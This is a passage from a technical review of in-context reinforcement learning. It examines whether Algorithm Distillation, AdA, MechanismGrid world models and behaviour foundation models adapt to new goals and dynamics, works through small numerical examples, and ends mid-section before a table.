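How much the network must infer depends on what the context leaves out. If the context contains all the information the source algorithm had, the second factor is the same for every task, because the source was not given the task either. The sum then reduces to the source algorithm. If the context covers only the last few episodes of a long run, the network has to infer the task to estimate what the source had learned by then. A goal that never occurred in training would have probability zero, as in the four-by-four grid with the missing block.

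### Four environments with a hidden goal

In Dark Room, the agent starts each episode at the centre of a nine-by-nine grid and has 20 steps. It can move in four directions or stay put. It observes only its own coordinates and gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends on the goal cell. A harder version has a larger room and gives the reward only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a random cell and must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, with a reward of 1 for each. Watermaze is a three-dimensional room with a hidden platform and coloured patterns on the walls, which the agent sees through a camera.

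| Environment | Possible tasks | AD compared with RL² |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 81 goal cells | Same final level |
| Dark Room (Hard) | 289 goal cells | Same final level |
| Dark Key-to-Door | 6,561 pairs of key and door cells | Same final level |
| Watermaze | A continuous range of positions | Within 13% |

Laskin and colleagues recorded learning histories from two standard algorithms. For the grid worlds, they recorded 2,000 from A3C, run with 100 copies of an agent in parallel, and for Watermaze, 4,000 from DQN. The comparison agents, trained with RL², practiced for a billion steps, while AD did not interact with the environments until the test.

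Laskin and colleagues used separate training and test tasks but did not report how many of the 81 Dark Room goals they held out. Later studies do report the split. For example, *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks 73 goals at random for training and keeps the other eight for testing. Most held-out cells then have training goals on several sides, so the held-out rewards fall within the range covered in training.

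Key-to-Door has many more tasks, and the agent did nearly as well as possible on them although it had trained on fewer than 2,000. Laskin and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks. Agents trained on 1, 9 or 18 tasks did not improve on the test tasks, those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat, and the best agents were trained on 1,212 or 2,424. But if the 1,212 pairs were drawn at random, each cell held the key in about 15 tasks and the door in about 15, so the test tasks were mostly new pairings of familiar cells. With 37 random pairs, about 63% of the cells would never have held the key, which may partly explain why the agents with few training tasks did badly.

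### A bandit with the odds reversed

One experiment used a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The source algorithm was UCB (Upper Confidence Bound), which pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time in training and even-numbered 95% of the time at test. AD did almost as well as UCB on the reversed bandits. RL² did well on the training distribution but fell behind AD after the reversal, and expert distillation did poorly on both.

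Laskin and colleagues correctly describe the test as out of distribution, but the change was in how often each kind of bandit came up. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) give the odds for their own version in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. In 95% of their training bandits, each odd arm pays with a probability between 0.5 and 1 and each even arm with a probability between 0 and 0.5. The other 5% swap the two ranges. They trained on 10,000 bandits, so about 500 already favoured the even arms. The test rewards were therefore within the range that training sampled, but in a part that it sampled rarely.

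An agent that had learned these odds perfectly would notice the reversal quickly. It would start with a belief of 19 to 1 that the odd arms were better. An untried odd arm gives no reward with probability 0.25 on average if the odd arms are the good ones, and 0.75 if they are the bad ones, so each such failure shifts the odds towards the even arms by a factor of three. After three failures on three different odd arms, the odds are 27 to 19 in favour of the even arms, with 97 pulls remaining.

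AD may never have learned a preference for the odd arms. UCB treats all arms alike, so its histories show a learner that tries the even arms too and drops them only when they yield little reward. If the context holds every pull, a perfect copy of UCB ignores the arms' numbers. RL² earns more reward in training if it tries the odd arms first, but this habit lowers its reward when the even arms are more likely to be the good ones. This would explain the gap between the two methods, though Laskin and colleagues did not test the explanation.

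### Going back to where the reward was

Marks's objection starts from the similarity of the Dark Room tasks, each of which is to walk to a fixed cell in the same empty grid. Once the context includes a rewarded step, it also includes the goal's coordinates. The agent could therefore follow a simple rule: go to where an earlier episode ended in reward, and wander if none did. Marks suspected that the AD agents had learned roughly this, with a few refinements, such as trying another part of the room after an episode without reward. Such a rule only helps an agent return to a fixed place.

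The rule explains all the results in the small room. It needs about one episode of memory, the same amount at which AD began to improve. It also fits a test in which Laskin and colleagues filled the context with part of the source algorithm's history, taken from anywhere between near-random and near-expert play. AD improved from every starting point until it was close to optimal, and it got there faster from better ones. Any single reward in a mediocre history reveals the goal, and better histories contain more rewards.

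The wandering half of the rule works less well in the larger room. An agent that picks among the five moves at random ends a 20-step episode about four cells from where it started, but the corners of the larger room are 16 moves from the centre. The agent has to search more systematically to find distant goals reliably, so Marks's refinement matters here.

In Key-to-Door, the agent starts in a random cell, so it can't rely on replaying a successful sequence of moves. It has to reach two remembered cells in the right order from wherever it is, which takes a longer rule of the same kind.

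One commenter thought that Watermaze, with its camera images, was a more substantial problem. Marks replied that returning to the place where the last episode ended in reward would work there too. Recognising that place from images takes real perceptual skill. But the agent always starts from the centre, so if it also starts facing the same way, repeating its earlier moves might be enough.

AD's bandit result is harder to explain as a habit. Suppose ten arms give a reward with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. An agent that stays with an arm until it fails to give a reward, then jumps to a random arm, gets a reward on about 77% of pulls in the long run, because it leaves even the best arm after one failure. To come close to UCB, AD probably had to weigh several results for each arm. The network does seem to have copied a learning algorithm in this case, but UCB is a short rule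 that applies only to bandits.

Marks also thought expert distillation failed because experts reach the goal in every episode, so the network never learns to behave differently when no reward comes. It probably keeps walking to one of the training goals. Laskin and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to missing exploration. The control therefore shows that AD learned to search, but not that it learned anything more general.

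Another commenter asked why a network that imitates a slow learner should learn so much faster than the learner did, and guessed that copying a good earlier run is such an easy rule that the network ends up following it. Laskin and colleagues attribute the speed to the training data, though the two explanations may both be right. The 100 copies of the A3C agent learned together, but each history followed only one of them, so progress in that history was faster than the copy's own experience could have produced. In a further test with a single agent, they kept only every tenth episode, cutting 2,000 episodes to 200, and AD again learned much faster than its source.

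In other replies, one reader suggested that some real distillation might be happening alongside the simple rules. Marks answered that the tasks seemed chosen to be solvable with a short memory, and that an agent could not estimate the rules of a large environment with random events if its observations kept dropping out of the context. Another reader thought that generative models can already simulate agents, so even a faithful copy of an RL algorithm would not be very surprising.

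Marks also said it would be strong evidence for a general learning algorithm if an agent trained on Dark Room learned, from its context alone, to collect keys and unlock boxes. Laskin and colleagues trained and tested separately in each environment, so they did not try anything like this.

### New goals, but not new controls

Sinii and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same kind, keeping the room but changing what the agent's actions did. In their version of Dark Room, each action is a sequence of three moves, giving 125 possible actions. They trained AD on 50 of these and used separate sets of goals for training and testing.

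With the familiar actions, AD reached new goals about as well as old ones. Its success rate dropped when the 50 actions were shuffled, so that action 7, for example, did what action 12 used to do. Replacing them with 50 unseen actions also lowered it. The room and the reward stayed the same. An agent that worked out the effects of its actions from experience could have recovered, but AD's weights encoded the original effects.

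Adding shuffled actions to the training data did not help, but a redesigned network, Headless-AD, did. It uses the random action labels described earlier and changes them at each training step, so the network has to learn from the context what each action does. It performed well on shuffled actions, on unseen actions and on all 125 actions together. An in-context learner can therefore adapt to new controls if its design and training require it to.

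Plain AD found goals in new positions, but the positions were of a familiar kind and the room's rules stayed the same. An agent could get these results just by returning to a spot where it had been rewarded, so they do not show whether the agent could search for a plan to reach a different kind of goal.

### The limits of imitation

Researchers have since scaled AD up to many domains, but much recent work deals with the limits of its training histories. According to *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), AD and similar methods tend to reproduce the source algorithm's poor choices along with its good ones. The paper proposes that the network also learn a model of the environment in context and use it to plan. Thinning the histories can speed up learning, but *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) found that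 learning becomes unstable if too little of the history remains.

The content of the histories matters most when test goals lie outside the training range. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) introduced tests in which the agent must also limit unsafe behaviour, such as hitting obstacles. A version of AD that learns from optimal behaviour with added noise failed to adapt to out-of-distribution tasks. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the behaviour it had seen.

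Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with a different teacher. In their Dark Room, the training goals and obstacles lie towards the centre and the test ones towards the edge. Their teacher is a hand-designed program that searches until it finds a reward and afterwards takes the shortest safe path it knows to that spot. This is close to Marks's rule, but with a better search. A network trained on the teacher's histories improved from episode to episode on the test goals, so the rule can produce a rising learning curve even for goals in a part of the room that training seldom rewarded.

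The same approach worked less well for steering simulated robots towards hidden goals near the edge. In the last three episodes, the network reached the goal 49% of the time with a car-like robot and 17% with a simpler one. When the histories came from a conventional safe RL algorithm, the car rarely reached the goal.

Memory also limits AD. Ma and colleagues interrupted a bandit task halfway through with random, unrewarded actions. An AD agent with a short context forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. One with a long context handled a 50-step interruption, the length used in training, but did much worse at 100 and 200 steps. A version that compresses old experience into a fixed-size memory matched UCB at both longer lengths.

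In all these tests, the goal stays fixed once the task has begun. A survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), warns that training on histories of unchanging tasks may teach a network to keep relying on whatever previously led to a high return. If the goal moved partway through, such an agent might keep returning to a cell that no longer gives reward.

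## New rules in a familiar world (AdA and MechanismGrid)

Plain Algorithm Distillation found goals in new places but did worse when its actions had new effects. Two larger projects, AdA and MechanismGrid, tested such changes more thoroughly, using dynamics that were new as a whole but made mostly of familiar parts. Both gave the system its goal directly, so they test the $c_d$ half of the pair $(c_d, c_r)$. This half also matters for retargeting, because an agent that misjudges how its world works will struggle to reach any goal in it.

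### The rules of XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) presented DeepMind's AdA (Adaptive Agent). AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of walls, plateaus and coloured objects, which it sees through a first-person camera. A goal is a condition, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for every frame in which it is true.

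The dynamics vary through production rules. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the new objects replace the ones in the condition. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the pair into a purple cube.

A generator makes each task by picking a goal and then adding a chain of one to four rules that produce the objects the goal needs. It also adds useless objects and dead-end rules, which can use up something essential and leave the task unsolvable. It then hides some or all of the rules. In one hand-made task, Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, but there is no black cube at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the ingredients.

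AdA always receives an encoded description of the goal, so it does not need to infer the goal from reward. It also receives its previous reward as an input, which can confirm that a plan worked.

XLand has more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks but builds them from few elements. Objects come in four shapes and three colours, and conditions use only four relations (near, touching, holding and seeing) and their negations. That allows fewer than 600 conditions for a single rule. The largest training pool had 500,000 games (a game is a goal with its rules), averaging 2.5 useful rules each. If the generator drew conditions evenly, each would occur about 2,000 times. A test game could therefore be new even though nearly all its rules were familiar.

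### How AdA learned

AdA is RL² on a much larger scale. The main single-player version had 353 million parameters and a transformer memory reaching back about 1,800 steps. It trained for 100 billion steps on a pool of 25 billion tasks. It had one to six attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task.

Two additions made this scale workable. A curriculum favoured tasks where AdA still predicted its own future reward poorly on its last attempt, a sign that it had more to learn. A smaller trained agent served as a teacher for the first four billion steps. In a separate comparison, a large transformer did much worse than a small one when trained without a teacher, but did better with one. The whole process took five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips.

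During training, AdA also learned to predict rewards and its own actions a few steps ahead. But it chooses actions directly from its policy, without using these predictions to compare plans, so any search over plans would have to happen inside the network.

### Held-out tasks and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with new layouts and games that were not in the training set. They scored each task by dividing AdA's reward on its last attempt by the best reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. Extra attempts raised the score on more than 80% of tasks. AdA kept improving for up to 13 attempts, more than twice the training maximum. On its first attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only for single attempts, so the later gains came from experience within the task.

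AdA and 100 people also attempted the same 30 hand-made tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. Median scores rose with the number of attempts for both, and on most tasks AdA's rose at least as steeply as the people's. The people complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly each adapted than of the scores they reached.

AdA could improve on some tasks without learning a hidden rule. Five of the 30 tasks have no production rules and mainly test memory for places, and three others show every rule from the start. On Wrong Pair Disappears, however, AdA tried different combinations until it found the one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently.

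AdA's failure on a task called Spacer Tool is especially relevant to whether it could search for plans. In this task, two objects must come together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which people managed to do. The rules use familiar conditions, but XLand tasks very rarely require using one object to move another. AdA knew the goal but did not find an unusual way to reach it, as we would expect if it relied on a stock of skills. However, this is only one task, and the pushing may have been too delicate for AdA.

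### More tasks and more varied tasks

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA agents trained on the 25-billion-task pool with agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks, made from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. At equal model size, the larger pool led to higher test scores. The gain was largest on the tasks where agents did worst, and it was larger for a transformer with 75 million parameters than for one with 23 million.

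The variety of worlds mattered as well as their number. Another comparison used the same games but replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of objects. In the empty room, transformers larger than 42 million parameters did worse than smaller ones. With varied worlds, performance kept improving up to 75 million parameters, the largest size tried. The two sets of agents had different teachers and test sets, so the layouts may not explain the whole difference.

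Costales and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, give a simpler example of a generator that produces many tasks but little variety. In their grid, the goal's row depends on the sum of 24 random numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. The sum can range from −24 to 24, but its standard deviation is only 4, so fewer than 1% of random tasks put the goal in the outer half of the rows. Agents trained on a deliberately varied set of goals did far better than agents trained on random samples.

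### What the open versions found

DeepMind did not release XLand, so Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built a simpler version on a flat grid, called *XLand-MiniGrid*. They kept the production rules but hid the goal as well as the rules, so the agent had to learn both from experience. They trained an RL² agent with a recurrent memory. On the hardest set of tasks, it was still well short of optimal after one trillion steps.

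They also left some types of goal out of training while keeping all the rules. The agent did much worse on the missing goals than on the training goals, even in the set with the least variety. This reverses the usual pattern, because the agent knew the environment but failed on rewards outside the training range. Nikulin and colleagues call the test preliminary, and their agent was much simpler than AdA, so a stronger learner might have done better.

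Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, used the same grid to test Algorithm Distillation on a large scale. Collecting the learning histories took 50,000 GPU hours. The simpler of their two datasets has no production rules, so the agent only has to learn the goal and where the objects are. Over 500 episodes on unseen tasks, the agent's average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. The source agents had reached 0.915 on the tasks they trained on.

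The larger dataset covers nearly 30,000 tasks with up to nine rules. Algorithm Distillation reached a similar level on unseen tasks, but faster. It did worse on its training tasks as the number of rules increased. Since it had not fully learned those tasks, unfamiliarity alone can't explain its poor results on new ones.

### MechanismGrid

XLand's random generator makes it hard to know which combinations an agent has practised. Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) controlled which combinations the agent practised in *Scaling to Adapt*. In their MechanismGrid, an agent on a 17-by-17 grid with obstacles can move up, down, left or right, or wait. A hidden mechanism changes what these commands do.

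Training used nine mechanisms, one at a time:

- ordinary movement;
- commands rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees;
- left and right swapped;
- a wind blowing south;
- a wind blowing south on one side of the grid and north on the other;
- bouncing off walls;
- a gate that blocks sideways movement on even rows.

The test used ten pairs of mechanisms, such as rotated commands combined with a south wind. The model had encountered each mechanism separately but never two at once.

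The system is a world model, a network that predicts what an action will do. Its prediction is

$$\hat{z}' = F_\phi(E_\phi(o), a, \mathcal{D}_K),$$

where $E_\phi$ turns the current image $o$ into a list of numbers, $a$ is the action and $\hat{z}'$ is the predicted description of the next image. The context $\mathcal{D}_K$ contains $K$ transitions from random movement under the same mechanism, each consisting of an image, an action and the image that followed. The weights $\phi$ stay fixed at test time. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions, and reward plays no part.

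Yan and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it was closer to the true next image than to an image of the agent in any other free cell. On the unseen pairs, accuracy rose from 31.6% with no context to 69.3% with 256 transitions.

They then altered the context to see which information in it the model used. In this separate run, accuracy was 31.8% with no context and 69.1% with a normal one. Accuracy was also 69.1% when the transitions came from a different map with the same mechanism, but it was 22.0%, lower than with no context, when they came from the right map with the wrong mechanism. Repeating one transition 256 times gave 36.8%. The model was therefore learning from what the actions did, and it needed varied examples.

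### Planning with the model

A world model only makes predictions, so Yan and colleagues added a planner to choose the actions. The planner receives a picture of the goal and proceeds as follows:

1. It samples 128 sequences of four actions.
2. It uses the world model to predict where each sequence leads.
3. It scores the predictions with a second network, which estimates the distance to the goal.
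4. It samples new sequences resembling the best 16, and does this several times.
5. It carries out the first action, looks at the new image and plans again.

On the unseen pairs, the planner reached the goal within 28 actions in 7.7% of tasks without context and 42.3% with 256 transitions as context. When those transitions came from the wrong mechanism, it succeeded in 2.4% of tasks. The planner is designed as a retargetable search, and like value iteration, it fails when its model of the world is wrong.

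Prediction errors also build up. If each step is correct 69% of the time and errors are independent, all four steps are correct only $0.69^4 \approx 23\%$ of the time. Replanning after every action helps because the planner then starts from the true position.

More training did not reliably help. As computing power increased, the amount by which context raised the planner's success rate grew to 45.9 percentage points, then fell to 26.6. Over the same range, the model got better at predicting single mechanisms, but its error on unseen pairs of mechanisms eventually rose. Yan and colleagues call this compositional overfitting.

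### A familiar kind of rule that the model missed

Tests on pairs of mechanisms measure recombination, but a second study with MechanismGrid comes closer to testing new rules. Yan and colleagues trained on a larger catalogue of single mechanisms, each time leaving one out and testing on it. The table shows how results changed from no context to 256 transitions for five of the held-out mechanisms. For comparison, the last column gives the planner's results when it used exact distances to the goal, which an ordinary agent would not have.

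| Mechanism left out | Related mechanisms in training | Prediction accuracy | Planner success | Success with exact distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands rotated by 90° | 22 other rearrangements of the four directions | 33.9% → 98.9% | 0.0% → 65.1% | 0.0% → 99.5% |
| South wind, one cell | The other three directions, and two-cell winds | 27.0% → 90.3% | 32.3% → 56.8% | 80.2% → 89.1% |
| Moves of two cells | Moves of one and three cells | 48.6% → 87.8% | 3.1% → 8.9% | 4.2% → 40.6% |
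| Moves of three cells | Moves of one and two cells | 48.9% → 67.3% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 8.9% → 10.4% |
| Gate on even rows | Gates on odd rows and on columns | 66.8% → 87.3% | 13.0% → 30.7% | 71.9% → 84.4% |

The rotation is only partly new, because each change in it, such as "up" moving the agent right, also occurs in five of the other rearrangements. The model had to recombine four familiar changes, and it did so almost perfectly. It handled moves of three cells, which are longer than any used in training, much less well than moves of two cells, which fall between the training lengths.

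When the gate should have stopped the agent, accuracy fell from 52.6% without context to 0.4% with it. The model nearly always predicted that the agent would pass through, and its predictions overall were almost exactly what ordinary movement would produce. The combined gate result still looks good because these blocked moves made up only 507 of the 4,096 test predictions for each trained model, and accuracy on the rest must have been above 99%.

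This looks like a failure of task inference. Most transitions in the context were consistent with ordinary movement, a mechanism the model had learned well, and it seems to have inferred that mechanism despite the exceptions. Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation. The rule the model missed, the even-row gate, was closely related to the odd-row gate and both column gates, which it had learned in training.

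A new kind of rule would need an effect that no training mechanism had, such as a door that opens only after the agent has waited three times. Neither the 69.3% on unseen pairs nor AdA's results on new games measure how well a system would handle such a rule.

### When a new rule calls for adaptation

A change in the dynamics tests adaptation only if the agent needs to know about it. Smirnov and colleagues used their windy grid to show that a hidden parameter may add little to prediction once the agent's position is known. This happens in different ways in two other environments. In one, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9, but knowing that probability adds little anywhere in the grid (0.062 on their measure, or 0.055 in the situations a randomly moving agent meets). In the other, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. The corners produce very different movement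 (1.006), but the point's position and velocity usually reveal which one is pulling (0.109).

To check that evidence was building up in the agent's state, Smirnov and colleagues moved the agent to a random place in the windy grid every ten steps. The value of knowing the wind rose from 0.078 to 0.411, and to 0.723 when they moved the agent every two steps.

Their measure concerns only prediction, and they trained no policies. For an agent pursuing a goal, the right question is whether the best behaviour changes with the dynamics. One way to express this is the gap

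$$\Delta = \max_{\pi(a \mid h)} \mathbb{E}_\theta[J_\theta(\pi)] - \max_{\pi(a \mid s)} \mathbb{E}_\theta[J_\theta(\pi)],$$

where $J_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under dynamics $\theta$. The first policy can use the whole history $h$, and the second only the current state $s$. If $\Delta$ is zero, one fixed policy does as well as any that adapts. When actions sometimes fail, for example, an agent heading for an exit can just try again, whatever the failure rate. Small changes in gravity or viscosity may likewise leave one robust policy good enough for every variant.

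MechanismGrid shows that prediction can improve greatly with little improvement in control. Across the four one-cell winds, context raised average prediction accuracy from 27% to 89%, but it raised the success rate of the planner with exact distances only from 80% to 85%. The planner could correct for the drift after each step without detecting the wind. With rotated commands, it never succeeded without context, because the same command leads towards the goal under one rotation and away from it under another.

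## An experiment that varies environments and rewards separately

While AdA and MechanismGrid tested only adaptation to new rules, Grigsby and colleagues varied the rules and the rewards separately within one small world. They compared a meta-RL agent based on RL² with a behaviour foundation model (BFM) on the combinations. A BFM is an agent trained without rewards to handle many possible reward functions, one of which is fitted at test time.

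The meta-RL agent could pursue new rewards only after training with many others. The BFM could pursue new rewards without having trained on any, but only if all its training was in a single environment.

### ColorGrid

The world, called ColorGrid, is a square of five by five or nine by nine cells, each with its own reward value. At every step, the agent earns the value of the cell it is in, so the best strategy is to find the most valuable cell and stay there. The agent moves smoothly, by up to one cell per step in each direction. An episode lasts 60 steps in the smaller grid and 80 in the larger.

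The agent observes a false position because a hidden shuffle gives each cell the coordinates of another. Movement within a cell looks normal, but crossing a boundary makes the observed position jump to an unrelated place. Each shuffle is a different environment, $c_d$, and the nine-by-nine grid has $81!$ of them, or about $6 \times 10^{120}$. The reward parameter $c_r$ is the list of cell values, which are random numbers centred on zero.

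Grigsby and colleagues created 10,000 shuffles and 10,000 lists of values for training, and another 10,000 of each for testing. The same generator produced both sets, so the test tasks are no more extreme than the training tasks. The experiment varies how many shuffles and how many lists the agent trains on, and pairs every chosen shuffle with every chosen list. It measures improvement over six episodes on both training tasks and new ones.

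The meta-RL agent generalised better when trained on more environments or more rewards, but it needed many of both to do as well on new tasks as on training tasks. When trained on only a few rewards, it overfitted to them. The BFM adapted in a single environment regardless of how many reward functions it was tested on. It never used the reward labels in its training data, so all of these rewards were new to it. When trained on several environments, it failed even on those.

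Both agents in the comparison learned from recordings of random movement, which suits a BFM but puts meta-RL at a disadvantage. In a separate test on the five-by-five grid, meta-RL did much better when it collected its own data.

Memory, however, gave the meta-RL agent an advantage over the BFM. The shuffle changes only what the agent observes, so moving diagonally towards one corner for nine steps always brings it to that corner. From there, an agent that remembers its moves can work out its true position without identifying the shuffle. The BFM could not do this because it based each action only on its current observation and goal. Grigsby and colleagues did not check whether the meta-RL agent used this method, so its success on new shuffles does not show that it inferred them.

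### How a BFM takes a new goal

The BFMs in this comparison build on successor features, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed for cases where the reward changes but the environment does not. Each state $s$ has a list of features, $\phi(s)$, and the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s) = \phi(s) \cdot z.$$

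The weights $z$ represent the goal. Barreto and colleagues compare them to the changing tastes of an animal, which values food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty.

The successor features $\psi(s, a)$ are the features the agent can expect to collect in the future after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later ones discounted. Since the goal's weights stay the same throughout, they can come outside the sum:

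$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \phi(s_t) \cdot z\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \phi(s_t)\right] \cdot z = \psi(s,a) \cdot z.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return of the action. The formula separates what the agent knows about the world, $\psi$, from what it is trying to achieve, $z$. An agent that has learned $\psi$ can evaluate an action for a new goal with one multiplication per feature.

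At test time, the BFM first has to find $z$. It takes some states with their rewards and chooses the weights that fit them best by least squares:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left( r_i - \phi(s_i) \cdot z \right)^2.$$

Suppose there are two features, and the agent receives a reward of 2 in a state with features $(1, 0)$, −1 in a state with $(0, 1)$ and 1 in a state with $(1, 1)$. The weights $z = (2, -1)$ fit all three exactly. Now suppose that the agent can take action A, with $\psi = (3, 1)$, or action B, with $\psi = (1, 4)$:

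| Goal | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = (2, -1)$ | $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 5$ | $1 \times 2 + 4 \times (-1) = -2$ | A |
| $z = (-1, 2)$ | $3 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = -1$ | $1 \times (-1) + 4 \times 2 = 7$ | B |

If the rewards change and the second set of weights fits them, the agent switches from A to B without further training. More generally, it prefers A whenever $2z_1 > 3z_2$. Doubling every reward doubles both scores, so the choice stays the same.

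Unlike the simplified example, a full BFM learns a different $\psi$ for each $z$, because what follows an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards, which depends on its goal. During training, it draws many values of $z$ at random and treats each $\phi(s) \cdot z$ as a made-up reward. For each reward, it learns a policy $\pi_z$ and that policy's successor features. The BFM is therefore trained on many goals that nobody had to design.

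### How far "any reward" goes

The best-known BFM method, forward-backward representation (FB), learns the features and the predictions together. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proved that an exact FB representation gives the optimal policy for any reward function in its environment.

But an exact representation is usually impractical. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, showed that it needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, and a continuous world has infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the predicted value of the best behaviour will be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount for some rewards. They also proposed a simpler version that learns $\psi$ for one fixed policy, as in the example above, and uses it to pick better actions. On average,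 it did 24% better than FB on new rewards.

Another problem is that some rewards are not weighted sums of the features. If the state with features $(1, 1)$ had given a reward of 2 instead of 1, no weights would have fitted all three states. Least squares would have given $z = (2.33, -0.67)$, with an error of 1/3 in each state. The agent would still have chosen A, but such errors can change which option it chooses.

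Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, explain how. Least squares minimises the total error over all states, so a large number of unimportant states can outweigh the few that matter. For example, suppose 99 states have a single feature equal to 1 and a reward of −0.1, while one state has a feature of 3 and a reward of 3. The best fit is

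$$z = \frac{99 \times (-0.1) + 3 \times 3}{99 \times 1^2 + 3^2} = \frac{-0.9}{108} \approx -0.008.$$

The weight is negative, so the agent predicts the lowest reward for the best state and will try to avoid it. Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares answer and adjust $z$ to widen the gap between the predicted rewards of good states and bad ones. This raised FB's success rate from 77.5% to 88.8% on one maze task and improved results on 42 of 45 tasks with a simulated humanoid. The policies did not change, so the original estimate of the goal had been limiting their performance.

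### Finding the goal within a few episodes

BFMs usually fit $z$ to a large set of states already labelled with rewards. A meta-RL agent has to collect its own evidence, so Grigsby and colleagues needed a BFM that could do the same. They used OpTI-BFM, which Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*.

OpTI-BFM is not given the goal at the start. After every step, it adds the new state and reward to its least-squares estimate and computes which values of $z$ are still plausible. It then acts on the plausible goal with the highest predicted return. If that prediction is too high, the rewards it collects will soon correct it and narrow the range of plausible goals. UCB, the bandit algorithm that Laskin and colleagues distilled, uses the same kind of optimism.

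Rupf and colleagues tested this on three simulated bodies with four tasks each. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, OpTI-BFM did as well as the same BFM with a $z$ fitted to 50,000 labelled states. They also changed the goal mid-run by raising or lowering a walker's target speed after 10,000 steps. The standard version responded slowly because it gave old rewards as much weight as new ones. OpTI-BFM tracked the target better when older rewards counted for less, but if their weight fell too quickly, its estimate of the goal stayed too uncertain for the agent to act well.

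In this system, the designers wrote the procedure that turns rewards into a goal, whereas an RL² agent learns it during training. The learned procedure can have a built-in assumption that the goal is one of those the agent trained on, as in the four-by-four grid with the missing block. Least squares has no such assumption built in, so it returns a $z$ for any rewards. It also uses no information about which goals are likely, which may be why the BFM in ColorGrid took most of its six episodes to settle.

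### Why several environments break a BFM

Successor features depend on the dynamics. If the effects of A and B were swapped, an agent with the old $\psi$ and the correct goal $z = (2, -1)$ would still choose A and get −2 instead of 5.

Training on both environments would not help an agent that cannot tell them apart. It would learn the average outcome of each action. For both A and B, the average is

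$$\tfrac{1}{2}(3, 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 4) = (2,\ 2.5).$$

The two actions now get the same score for every possible goal, so the agent can identify exactly what is rewarded and still have no basis for choosing between them. The problem is worse in ColorGrid, because crossing a boundary from one observed cell can lead almost anywhere, depending on the shuffle.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) had reported the same problem in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*. To address it, they give the BFM a short recording of random movement in the new environment, without rewards. A transformer turns the recording into a description of the dynamics, which the BFM takes as an extra input. Another version, Rotation-FB, also ties the values of $z$ to this description during training, so that different environments use different regions of the goal space.

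They compared these methods with ordinary FB and with a version of FB that received a label for each environment. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Environments | FB | FB with labels | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random mazes | Training | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Random mazes | New | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Ant in wind | Training | 390 | 780 | 740 |
| Ant in wind | New | 250 | 50 | 640 |
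| Objects with varying friction | Training | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Objects with varying friction | New | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.55 |

When FB was given a label for each environment, it nearly solved the training environments, so ordinary FB must have failed there because it could not tell which environment it was in. But a label for a new environment is meaningless to the network, and in all three tests the scores fell by more than 90%, to below those of ordinary FB. Rotation-FB did much better because it described each environment by what happened in it. The friction test used values of 0.1–0.3, below the training range of 0.4–1.0.

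Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) likewise found in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* that memory helped when the state, the reward or a change in the dynamics was partly hidden.

### MetaBFM

Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two kinds of agent in a system called MetaBFM. A transformer estimates the dynamics from the history of the trial and updates its estimate at every step. It is trained without reward to predict which action led from one moment to the next and what its own internal representation of the next moment will be. The BFM then treats the estimate of the dynamics as part of the state.

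In ColorGrid, adding this estimate to an ordinary BFM was enough for it to adapt across many environments, and its performance on new tasks improved as the training set grew. Grigsby and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded movements while the wind and gravity varied. The table gives the error in the positions of its joints:

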